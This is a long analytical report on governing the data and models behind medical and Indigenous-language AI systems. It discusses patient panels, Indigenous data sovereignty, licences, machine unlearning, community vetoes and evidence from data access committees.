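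Doctors have a means of pressure that patient panels lack. During a dispute over doctors' contracts in May 2026, the BMA urged practices to stop sharing patient data with outside organisations (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). A panel of 12 patients could resign in protest, but that would not stop the records from being shared.

By June 2026 the independent group had also gained a GP as a specialist adviser, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026). This was probably not a response to Foresight, since NHS England had finished interviewing for a clinician's post by the time the group heard about the pause. But having a GP in the group makes it more likely that someone will ask whether GPs know about a project.

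### Brain recordings and unforeseeable uses

Foresight's developers could at least say what the model was for. That is harder for developers of a brain foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on recordings of brain activity. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that developers hide a short stretch of each recording and have the model predict the missing part from what comes before and after. This teaches the model the usual patterns of brain activity without labels such as "seizure".

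Developers can then adapt it to a new task with very few labelled examples. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately. A person who let researchers record their sleep 20 years ago could therefore have contributed to a dementia test that nobody had planned at the time. Developers also combine old clinical and research recordings with data from consumer devices, so one model may use data from people who agreed to quite different terms.

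Hanley and colleagues argue that stewardship, dignity and collective governance may suit brain data better than ownership and copyright, which have begun to shape debates about training data for language models. They suggest baseline safeguards to use while the field matures.

Participatory design and standing review forums are two ways to put collective governance into practice. In participatory design, people who have given recordings, or who live with conditions such as epilepsy, help developers choose the data and the first uses before training. A standing forum would then review each new use. The forum is more important for these models because a developer can adapt them to a new use with only five examples, long after the design meetings have ended. Finding members could be difficult, since a company that sells headbands can email its customers, but an archive of old hospital recordings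 may have no way to reach the patients. Patient organisations could represent these patients, though the patients would not have chosen them.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for general-purpose models. People can give useful advice about a particular use, but a model's developers may not know how it will be used, and those who later build on it may have little power to change it. The paper proposes adding a middle layer, called the subfloor, between the general model and the finished applications, which would hold the data, rules and technical tools that applications in one field share.

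In the hospital's case, the bottom layer would be the general language model it started from, which its patients can't influence. The middle layer would be the version trained on clinical notes, and the top layer would include the tool that drafts discharge summaries. A patient panel could set rules at the middle layer, for example that no application may answer questions about named patients. The panel would only have to review each new kind of use before the hospital allowed it, rather than foresee every product, much as NIH makes developers return to its committee if their plans change. This works only while the hospital hosts the model.

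### Whether taking part changes anything

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue that consulting people cannot repair a badly conceived system. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or produce data are already doing work for a model, often without knowing it or being paid. A brief consultation may add to that work while leaving the developer with all the power and a claim to legitimacy, a practice they call "participation-washing". Participation as justice requires lasting relationships and some real power for participants.

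Patients whose notes trained a hospital's model have already participated by supplying data. If the hospital then invites 12 of them to comment on the colour of a consent leaflet, it has consulted them without giving them any influence over the model. Paying the panel would recognise its work but wouldn't give it influence. For that, the panel would have to discuss the model's purpose or data while the hospital could still change them.

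Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Power to the People?*, a review of participatory AI that includes the case of a Māori organisation defending its community's rights over speech data. They distinguish participation that improves a model's performance, participation that improves the process of building it, and participation through which a community explores its own needs. Developers can easily take up the first and ignore the last. For example, patients could make the hospital's model more accurate by correcting its summaries without getting to discuss whether they wanted the model. Birhane and colleagues also warn that developers can co-opt participation, and that it can't solve every problem with AI.

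These criticisms apply most strongly to advice that nobody outside the institution can see. The Advisory Group for Data publishes its minutes, which show what it recommended and whether it supported each application. medConfidential searched such minutes for mentions of Foresight and cited their absence in its complaint to the regulator. The hospital could go further by publishing its panel's advice with a written reply that gives reasons for rejecting any of it. It could also commit not to begin training, or move to a wider stage of release, until it had replied.

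Patients would then have evidence to use if the hospital ignored them, and the hospital would have to defend its decision in public. It could still go ahead with the release. To be able to stop it, the nearby community would need a binding vote or legal control over the data.

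## Community control over data, licences and models

The Havasupai, who live at the base of the Grand Canyon in Arizona, had neither a binding vote nor secure legal control when researchers found new uses for their blood. In 1989 members of the tribe asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was becoming more common among them. The anthropologist brought in a geneticist, and their team collected blood from about 400 people between 1990 and 1994, according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* gives lower numbers, about 100 people in 1990 and 130 later. The team did not find the genetic link to diabetes it was looking for, and researchers went on to use the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins.

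The tribe found out in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, attended a dissertation presentation. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that donors had signed a form allowing research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", and that the university's ethics board had approved work on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. But donors said nobody had made this clear to them, and the tribal council had authorised a study of diabetes. The tribe sued in 2004. In 2010 the university's governing board apologised, returned the samples and agreed to pay 41 members $700,000, a sum reported in Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies.

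Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm. The tribe had about 650 registered members, according to a joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010), and a paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai describes all of them, including those who never gave blood. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US rules on research with human subjects did not apply to samples that researchers had separated from identifying information. Research on such samples can still stigmatise a group if the samples keep its name. Removing the tribe's name as well might have reduced the stigma, but it would not have helped members who objected to the research itself, which the tribe said conflicted with its cultural beliefs.

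### Rights that belong to a group

Indigenous data sovereignty addresses this kind of harm by giving rights to the group as well as to each donor. Two sets of principles, OCAP and CARE, describe those rights. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which began in health surveys in the late 1990s. An international group of Indigenous researchers and their colleagues published CARE in 2020 to complement FAIR, the open-science principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

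| Principles | Element | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP | Ownership | The community collectively owns information about itself |
| OCAP | Control | The community decides how others collect, use and share that information |
| OCAP | Access | The community can see its data wherever somebody keeps them |
| OCAP | Possession | The community physically holds the data, so that it can enforce the other three |
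| CARE | Collective benefit | The community gains from the use of its data |
| CARE | Authority to control | Others recognise the community's right to govern its data |
| CARE | Responsibility | People who use the data show how their work supports the community |
| CARE | Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage |

Possession of the blood samples would have made the biggest practical difference to the Havasupai. If the tribe had kept them and sent out portions for approved studies, the researchers would have had to ask again before studying schizophrenia. Keeping the original records is not enough to control an AI model trained on them, because whoever holds the weights may not need the records.

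### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a charitable radio and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, holds its own data and models. The organisation belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, and works to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) puts its archive at about 1,000 hours of speech from more than 30 years. To train a speech recogniser, Te Hiku first asked elders to read phrases aloud at the station, then ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and supplied over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

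Te Hiku Media describes itself in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) as the data's kaitiaki (guardian), not its owner. It does not release the recordings openly. It decides requests according to tikanga (Māori customs), and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. The Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, sets out these terms. The version for its speech tools, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, extends guardianship to models derived from the data.

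Outsiders can use those tools through a hosted API, but they must first sign a legally binding agreement, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). They promise not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, or for building collections of Māori text or speech. The last ban would stop a company from transcribing thousands of hours of Māori radio with Te Hiku's tool and training a rival model on the transcripts.

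The public licence does not seem to set penalties, though if a user broke the agreement, Te Hiku could presumably close the account and sue. Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, for agreements between Māori groups and outside organisations, by contrast lists immediate loss of access, notice to governing bodies and legal action as possible consequences of a serious breach. Closing an account is the quickest remedy, and Te Hiku can do it only because it kept the model on computers it controls.

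### Speech data from isiXhosa speakers and people who stutter

Most language communities have no organisation like Te Hiku, so a licence may have to settle many decisions in advance. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) released recordings by eight speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language. Under the framework, ownership and licensing remain with the native-speaking community. But the language's about 8 million native speakers cannot meet to vote on each request to use the data.

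The Esethu licence lets researchers and African companies use the recordings freely. Companies from elsewhere must pay a fee, and the proceeds must fund new recordings made through a local partner, which creates paid work for speakers. If a non-African company used the recordings without paying, someone would have to notice the breach and take the company to court, because it would already have the files.

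Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. The assumptions they state do not seem to support this. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the first dataset cost and grows by 20% each quarter, so over a year it comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of that cost. At the original price per hour, this would pay for fewer than two new hours. The fee may still be fair, but it would need far more buyers, or much cheaper recording, to pay for that kind of growth.

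Access rules also don't cover what the labels on recorded speech mean, a decision that matters a great deal to people who stutter. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, write that people who stutter have often supplied recordings but have had little power over how others interpret them. The widely used Sep-28k collection consists of more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips. Its annotators, who apparently did not stutter, had an agreement score of only 0.11 when marking prolonged sounds, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers who stutter later changed the labels on over a quarter of the 2,621 clips they examined.

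Tang and colleagues work with AImpower, a nonprofit for people who stutter, which has recorded 51 English speakers. They wrote new labelling guidelines with speech therapists and AI professionals who stutter, then reviewed the results with the speakers. Participants pointed out cues that fluent listeners tend to miss, such as a change in breathing. Labelling affects how a model later handles stuttered speech, which some captioning systems delete by default, according to *Cripping AI* (2026). Vetting every user of a speech dataset would not ensure that captions accurately represent how its speakers talk.

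### BigCode's opt-outs

BigCode, a project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, let individuals remove their data but did not set up a community body. It collected code from public repositories into a dataset called The Stack and trained a model, StarCoder, on it in 2023. Code is rarely sensitive in the way a medical record is, but programmers leave names, email addresses and passwords in it.

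BigCode hosted its code dataset, The Stack, on Hugging Face, and the project's organisers made the decisions. Programmers could check whether the dataset included their code and ask the project to remove it. People who downloaded The Stack had to agree to respect the code's original licences and to keep updating to the latest version, so that removals would reach their copies. BigCode also paid crowd workers to mark personal information in a sample of files, which it used to train a detector for such information. Access to this sample had stricter terms. Applicants had to promise to use it only for work on removing personal information, and not to share it.

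StarCoder's licence let anyone run and adapt the model, but not for purposes such as producing malware, and anyone who passed it on had to pass on the restrictions. BigCode could refuse further access to someone who broke the terms, and a breach could lead to a legal claim. But BigCode had no way to check whether a downloader had deleted a programmer's code, or to switch off a copy of StarCoder. As with other licences, the restrictions could also be lost as people built on the model.

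The Stack included code by default, so programmers who had never heard of it could not object. Opt-out requests that arrived after training affected only later versions. The successor model, StarCoder2, released in 2024, used code from Software Heritage, a public archive that asks model developers to let authors exclude their work before training. Anyone who wants to download the new dataset's files in bulk needs an agreement with the archive. This gave the archive some control over access, but programmers still had no vote on what happened to the model.

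### Where control over data ends

According to *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026), this pattern is common among artists' organisations. The paper separates three layers of control. Storage covers where files are and who can reach them. Circulation covers the terms on which files move, including credit, payment and the right to leave. Learning covers who may train a model, and who then holds, changes and governs it. In the cases it examines, artists have real control over storage and circulation but little over a model after training.

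Fifteen British choirs agreed to let developers train models on recordings they had made for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. A data steward looked after the recordings, and legal advisers helped write the rules. But the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to them after the exhibition. In the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative of artists, each studio keeps its own archive, and members vote every quarter on who looks after the shared system. A member can withdraw work from the archive, but not from a model already trained on it.

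Perry and colleagues also warn against treating federated learning as a form of community control. In federated learning, the data stay where they are and only model updates go to a central server. A hospital could truthfully promise a small nearby community that patients' notes would never leave the local clinic, and still keep the finished model and sell access to it.

The evidence comes from a few arts projects. Te Hiku is an exception because it trained its own models and kept them. The gap seems to appear when one organisation gathers the data and another holds the model weights. This is the usual arrangement for patients, whose hospital or its partners hold the model.

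### What control over the model adds

Control over the model would let the community veto particular uses, take custody of the weights, receive a share of the benefits, and retire the model, none of which control over its notes allows.

A community that can veto particular uses of a model can accept it for one purpose and refuse it for another. The board that promotes New Zealand Sign Language wants more Deaf people involved in developing AI for the language. Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* that the board's chair, Catherine Greenwood, sees a very high risk if such tools misrepresent the language in health care or in court. With a veto, Deaf signers could allow a model for classroom practice and keep it out of courtrooms until Deaf testers were satisfied with it.

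A community that has custody of a model can enforce a veto over it. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has a synthetic Māori voice model, based on a speaker named Katipa, and has decided not to release it publicly. Keegan is instead discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, saying they should be the guardians "rather than the university", according to *Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). A company donated hosting and computing power for a year. After that, the guardians will need another donor or a budget for these costs, even if the model itself is free.

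The hospital and the community could also share custody of the model's weights. The hospital would encrypt the weights, split the key into two parts that are both needed to unlock them, and give one part to the community. Neither side could then start the model alone. This protection is limited, because the weights are unlocked in the computer's memory while the model runs, and an administrator might copy them.

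A share of the benefits could be money or services. If the hospital earned £200,000 a year from hosting and 3,000 of the 100,000 patients belonged to the community, a proportional share would be £6,000 a year. A promise of better care might be worth much more. The Havasupai settlement included scholarships for tribal members and plans for the tribe and the university to seek funding for a new health clinic.

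### What withdrawal does to a trained model

The right to retire a model matters because deleting a patient's notes doesn't change weights already trained on them. To change the weights, the hospital has to retrain the model or try machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular records.

The only fully reliable method is to train again without the records. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make this cheaper. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. If the hospital divided its patients into 20 parts and one patient left, it would have to retrain only one model of the 20. But if 60 patients from random parts left in the same month, the chance that any given part lost nobody would be

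0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the hospital would have to retrain about 19 of the 20. The models would also tend to be less accurate, because each would learn from only 5,000 patients.

Some methods that need less computation than retraining adjust a trained model's weights until it stops producing the unwanted material. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight of these methods on language models. Most reduced copying, but all except one had severe privacy leakage, so an attacker could still tell which texts the developers had tried to remove.

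Models can also recover material that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Such methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo many of the changes. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger trained treated models further on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts.

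These experiments used general language models, and newer methods may do better. Even so, a hospital should not tell patients that it has erased their data from a model just because the model no longer repeats their notes. It could promise to delete the notes at once, block queries about the patients, leave the notes out of the next version and switch off the current version by a fixed date. If it had published the model's weights, it could promise only to delete the notes and leave them out of the next version.

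The hospital could prepare for the whole community to withdraw by training the main model on the other 97,000 patients and using the community's notes only to train a separate add-on. Deleting the add-on would restore the main model exactly. But an add-on trained on only 3,000 people might memorise more about each of them, so the hospital would have to test it separately for leakage.

### A co-governance board for the hospital

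Suppose the hospital and the community agree to share decisions about the language model. Their agreement has to say who votes and what happens when they disagree. A workable set of rules might be:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Seats | Four members chosen by the community, three by the hospital, one by other patients, and an outside chair acceptable to both sides |
| Quorum | Six members, including at least three from the community |
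| Ordinary decisions | A majority of those present |
| Veto | Three community members can block any use that singles out the community, any new training on its notes and any release of weights |
| Emergency stop | The chair or any two members can suspend the model until the next meeting |
| Appeal | Three outsiders can return a decision if the board broke its rules or overlooked evidence, but cannot approve a use over a veto |

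Without the veto, the other five members could outvote the community every time. The quorum stops the hospital from calling a meeting when most of the community's members are away. It also lets those members block decisions by not attending, so the agreement should specify what happens to the model in the meantime. The safest default is to let existing uses continue and allow no new ones.

The first difficult request comes from university researchers. They want to run old discharge notes through the hosted model to estimate how many patients in each neighbourhood have untreated alcohol problems. The health service will use the results to decide where to put a clinic. The hospital's three members support the plan.

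A community member asks how often the model is wrong. The hospital has doctors check a sample and finds that the model wrongly reports alcohol problems in 12% of community patients who have none, compared with 4% of other patients. If the true rate is 5% in both groups and the model catches every real case, it will report

5% + 0.95 × 12% = 16.4%

for the community and 8.8% for everyone else. The study would make the community appear to have almost twice as many alcohol problems as its neighbours when there was no difference at all.

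Three of the community's members veto the request. The fourth votes for it, because people in the community need a clinic and an imperfect estimate might help them get one. The university appeals, and the outsiders find that the board followed its rules.

The researchers then submit a new plan. Doctors will read every note that the model flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. The paper will report results for whole districts, in which the community is a small minority. The board will see the paper 30 days before publication and may add a reply, but can't change the findings. Access will end after six months. This time all four community members agree, and the board approves the plan by eight votes to one. The hospital member who votes against it argues that district figures are too coarse to show where the clinic should go, which may be a drawback of the compromise.

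### Who speaks for a community

In theory, the board works because the community can choose four members. The Havasupai have a tribal council, but many groups have no such body. At least 80 million people, more than 1% of the world's population, stutter, and they have no elected representative. Patients with HIV have as much to lose from the hospital's model as the community does, but a public election could reveal the HIV status of those who took part. A patients' organisation could name a member for them, although many patients would have had no say in choosing the organisation.

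It helps if the governing body represents the people the data came from. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi, each with its own dialect and knowledge, so no single Māori body could easily claim every recording. Keegan took a narrower approach and consulted the three iwi of the person whose voice the model imitates. For the hospital, fixed terms and open elections would make it harder for one family or faction to keep all four seats.

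Even legitimate representatives can't speak for everyone. A woman with a rare disease may want researchers to use her notes even though the board has refused, and her neighbour may object to a use that the board has approved. The hospital could use a person's notes only if both the person and the board agree. The neighbour could then keep their notes out of the approved use, but the hospital would still withhold the woman's. She could still join a separate study of her disease as an individual.

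A veto can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Defining the Social Licence of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Pierce, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) point out that including minorities in training data can expose them to misuse, while leaving them out can produce tools that miss their illnesses. If the board kept the community's notes out of every model, people in the community might get worse diagnoses. Before voting, the board should therefore see how accurate the model is for the community with and without those notes. The separate add-on would make this comparison easy to produce.

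### Unpaid work and dependence on institutions

Governing a model takes time. If the board meets ten times a year and each meeting takes three hours plus five hours of reading, the community's four board members will spend 320 hours a year on it. At £25 an hour that comes to £8,000, more than the community's £6,000 share of the hosting fees. Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid stewardship falls to whoever can afford to do it, often not the people the system is meant to serve. Even an established organisation can run short of time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that its small team can't respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

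The hospital should pay the board's costs, but a board that depends on the hospital for money, meeting rooms and technical advice may become reluctant to oppose it. Paying several years' costs in advance into a trust that the community controls would reduce this pressure, as would funding an independent expert to check the hospital's leakage tests. Some imbalance would remain because the hospital still employs the people who run the model.

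### Outsiders who never signed

Agreements bind only the people who sign them. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and the model can transcribe Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), members of Te Hiku's language project asked where the developers of such models had got their Indigenous data and who had given them the right to build on it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). Te Hiku's licence could not settle either question, because OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's permission to collect audio from public websites.

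The law gives communities little help in controlling their data. Kukutai notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. The UN declaration on Indigenous rights creates no direct means of enforcement, according to Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024). Anderson and Christen explain in *Chuck a copyright on it* that copyright often belongs to whoever made a recording, so the people recorded may have no legal say over it. Communities can attach digital labels to material in archives and databases, stating their conditions for its use, but users have no legal duty to obey them.

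Keeping the data off the open web protects it better than any of these. OpenAI could collect broadcasts that people had put online, but not recordings that Te Hiku had never published. Outsiders can't scrape the hospital's notes either, so its community has a stronger practical position than speakers of a language that is already widespread online, provided the hospital never publishes the weights. As recently as November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued at a summit that Māori data should stay in Māori hands and not go to large technology companies (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

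### The conflict with open science

Scientists have good reasons to want open data and models, which let others check published results, find errors and build on the work without asking permission. A community veto can also suppress an unwelcome finding. If the Havasupai council had controlled every use of the samples, it could have blocked the study of the tribe's origins because of what the study might show.

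Supporters of community control reply that openness mostly benefits those who already have computers and money. Te Hiku says this in its licence, and Rajab and colleagues give the same reason for charging foreign companies. The argument is stronger for restricting commercial use than for restricting verification. A researcher who wants to check the accuracy of Te Hiku's speech recogniser poses no commercial threat, and if a community refused every such request, everyone else would have to take its claims on trust.

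The two aims can often coexist. The Esethu licence keeps research use free, and Creative Commons, which writes widely used open licences, has published guidance on combining its licences with Indigenous labels. The hospital's board could let independent teams test the model inside the secure environment and publish any errors they found, while keeping its veto over new uses. But if a community refuses a study of its ancestry, no form of access will satisfy both the scientists who want to do it and the members who don't want the question studied at all.

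## Measured effects on harm, research and trust

Access committees and community vetoes delay some research and stop some entirely, so it matters how much harm they prevent. Suppose a hospital's access committee refuses one applicant in five and nobody reports a leak for three years. This doesn't show that the committee prevented harm, because there might have been no leak without it, or a leak might have gone unnoticed. To show that the committee reduces harm, someone would have to compare outcomes with and without it: breaches, people identified from the data, and harms such as a lost job or a refused insurance policy.

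Organisations more often report proxies, such as refusals, downloads or trust scores, which are easier to count but can mislead. For example, a patient panel might raise trust and so persuade more people to share their records. If the risk to each person stayed the same, more people would be harmed.

### Violation rates at NIH's repositories

dbGaP, NIH's controlled-access genetic database, has one of the longest records of rule-breaking. By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for its data and identified 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That is 0.09%, or about one violation per 1,100 approved requests.

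NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes all 38 cases. About a dozen were NIH's own mistakes, including a software bug that recorded a refusal as an approval. In seven cases, researchers did work not described in their requests. One user put controlled data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. In five cases, the only violation was publishing or presenting results too early. Most penalties were suspensions of one to six months. None of the entries describes anyone identifying a participant.

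The violation rate is based on the number of incidents, regardless of how many people each one affected. In one case, counted as a single violation, an investigator submitted data from 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded it before NIH had them destroy their copies.

In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, lists 40 confirmed violations across NIH's genomic repositories between July 2018 and May 2024, of which 36 involved restricted data. Ten of the 40 were papers that did not cite an NIH database, an omission GAO did not consider a security or data-management problem.

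GAO doesn't give the number of approved requests for the same years, but it reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, around 78% of which were approved. If every year had been like that one, the 40 violations would come to about 0.02% of approved requests. This doesn't show that researchers became more careful after 2018, because GAO's figures cover more repositories than dbGaP and may include annual renewals.

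### Why the counts are too low

NIH learned of these violations from researchers' annual and closing reports, from researchers who reported themselves and from whistleblowers. It did not routinely check whether recipients encrypted the data or locked their server rooms, and GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations. NIH has few other ways to detect violations involving downloaded data. *How does the risk of improper data use compare to dbGaP?*, a help page from the American health data cloud platform BDC, explains that nobody directly monitors dbGaP data after a user downloads it.

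Auditors tend to find more breaches when they look for them. In 2022 The BMJ, a medical journal, examined audits by NHS Digital, which then managed England's health data. Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) reports that hundreds of organisations, including drug companies and universities, had broken data-sharing agreements in seven years. None lost its access, according to IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high risk data, says BMJ*. A breach rate can't be calculated without the number of organisations audited, and an organisation can break an agreement without exposing anyone's data. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one approval in a thousand goes wrong.

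Even a closely monitored platform can have gaps in access control. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds data from more than a million volunteers, keeps researchers' work on its own platform, runs random audits and receives automatic alerts about large transfers. Yet the US health department's inspector general found that NIH had not ensured that its contractor limited authorised users' access as the programme's policies required (HHS OIG, *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, 2025).

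In *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) compared 321 papers based on UK Biobank data with the research aims UK Biobank had published for each project. They found that 25% of the papers had drifted substantially from those aims and 7% had no valid application number. The share that had drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. By comparison, dbGaP's seven recorded cases of undescribed research are 0.02% of its approved requests.

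That gap overstates the undercount. Maupin and colleagues deliberately chose topics known for formulaic papers, and UK Biobank may have approved some changes of aim without publishing them. Still, the 25% came from comparing papers with public documents, which any repository could do.

### Unreliable papers from open and gated data

Open and gated resources are hard to compare because they differ in many other ways. An early attempt compared the International Cancer Genome Consortium, which gates patients' data, with the Personal Genome Project, where volunteers publish their own. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, an account of the consortium's access office, objected that the comparison counted website viewers for the Personal Genome Project but authorised projects for the consortium. The objection is sound, although the office had an interest in defending gated access.

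More recent evidence concerns research quality. Paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale, can run the same simple analysis on thousands of pairs of variables. NHANES, an American health survey that anyone can download, suits this method. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) cites a count in which formulaic NHANES papers rose from four a year in 2014–2021 to 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Two large publishers then stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone, so careful researchers also lost places to publish.

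Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for the same pattern in 36 health data sources. They used earlier trends to forecast how many papers would use each source in 2023–2025, then compared the forecasts with the actual counts. For nine sources, the count exceeded the forecast range and the papers showed other warning signs, such as increasingly similar titles. Those nine sources were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,577 more than forecast.

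Spick and colleagues recommend controlled access, with researchers registering their analyses in advance, but their own data provide little evidence that existing gates help. Of the 31 sources they could analyse, 14 required registration, an application, credentials or a licence for at least the individual records, and five of those 14 (36%) were among the nine sources. Of the 17 they describe as openly available, four (24%) were among the nine.

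One explanation is that paper mills can use data that isn't gated. UK Biobank and FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study, require an application for individual records, but anyone can download summary results from them. Authors typically used these summaries for Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic variants to test whether something like smoking causes a disease. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, count just over 6,500 such studies published in 2024. PLOS One alone received nearly 1,800 such manuscripts that year.

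If UK Biobank and FinnGen count as open, the shares become three of 12 gated sources (25%) and six of 19 open ones (32%). With so few sources, neither tally shows a real difference. A credential requirement did not prevent rapid growth in publications using MIMIC, the hospital records behind Clinical-T5. Their annual number grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, almost as much as for NHANES (2.4-fold). Spick and colleagues measured publication trends and did not review each paper, so some of this growth may be good research.

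A certificate shows that someone has taken a course, but it doesn't stop them from writing a poor paper. Requiring a specific plan might help, if the repository later compares the papers with the plan. Maupin and colleagues suggest that repositories publish every approved change of aim and cancel projects that move too far from their original aims.

### Who gets to use the data

Gates may also affect who does research. In *Diversity and inclusion*, Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024) examined 5,219 papers on AI in critical care. They compared those that used MIMIC or eICU, two shared databases of hospital records, with those based on data available only to the original team.

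| Share with at least one such author | Shared data | Private data |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with an author in a low- or middle-income country | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| US papers with an author at a minority-serving institution | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| Papers with an author who is probably a woman | 71.8% | 73.0% |

Missing data make the difference for poorer countries less certain. Charpignon and colleagues could establish authors' countries for only 1,487 of the 2,307 papers on shared data, compared with 2,694 of the 2,912 on private data. If none of the remaining papers had an author in a poorer country, the share of papers with such an author would be 6.5% for shared data and 5.8% for private data. Their own version of this test found no significant difference. Teams with private data may also differ in other ways, such as by working at rich hospitals that collect their own records.

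Charpignon and colleagues call the shared databases open, but MIMIC requires credentials. Their study therefore supports opening closed data to anyone with credentials, but provides little evidence on whether removing that requirement would bring in more people. This gives the hospital a reason to prefer stage 3 of its release plan, which allows access for any credentialed researcher, over staying with three partners indefinitely.

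### Delays and research that never happens

Waiting for approval can take up part of a project's funding period. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey of 175 genetic epidemiologists about dbGaP. Of those who had received data, only 32% found it easy to apply, though 75% had the data within five months, which is 14% of a three-year grant period. *Population Data BC* reports an average wait of four to six months at a Canadian data centre.

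*Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes a project that had waited 34 months without receiving the government records it had requested. *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes* reports that a British trial team received English hospital data within the official target of 60 working days, but had already spent considerable time preparing the application.

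These figures aren't directly comparable, because some include preparation and others start when the researcher submits the form. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* warns that advertised access times often end at approval, although the researcher may still have to wait for training, ethics clearance or the data.

Research that never happens is harder to count, because surveys of people who received data leave out everyone who gave up or never applied. Some refusals have nothing to do with risk. A team in New Zealand sought records on 859 people who had all consented, and one of the eight agencies it asked declined because it lacked the capacity (*Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment*).

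A repository could estimate some of this loss by counting abandoned applications and asking the applicants why they stopped. It could also shorten the wait without lowering its standards. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* reports that approvals still often take many months and proposes writing access conditions in a form that software can process. A committee could then spend its meetings on the difficult requests.

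### Whether a say for participants changes their choices

Most of the evidence on participation comes from asking people what they would do. *Patients' knowledge, preferences, and perspectives about data protection and data control* asked patients about data altruism organisations, which under EU law collect data that people donate for the common good. The median willingness to share was 3 (neutral) on a five-point scale, and it rose to 4 (likely) when the description gave patient representatives a stronger role in decisions (p < 0.00001).

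A full point is a large change and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same people answered both questions, one after the other, so they could easily guess which change was supposed to matter. Showing each description to a separate, randomly chosen group would give a more reliable estimate.

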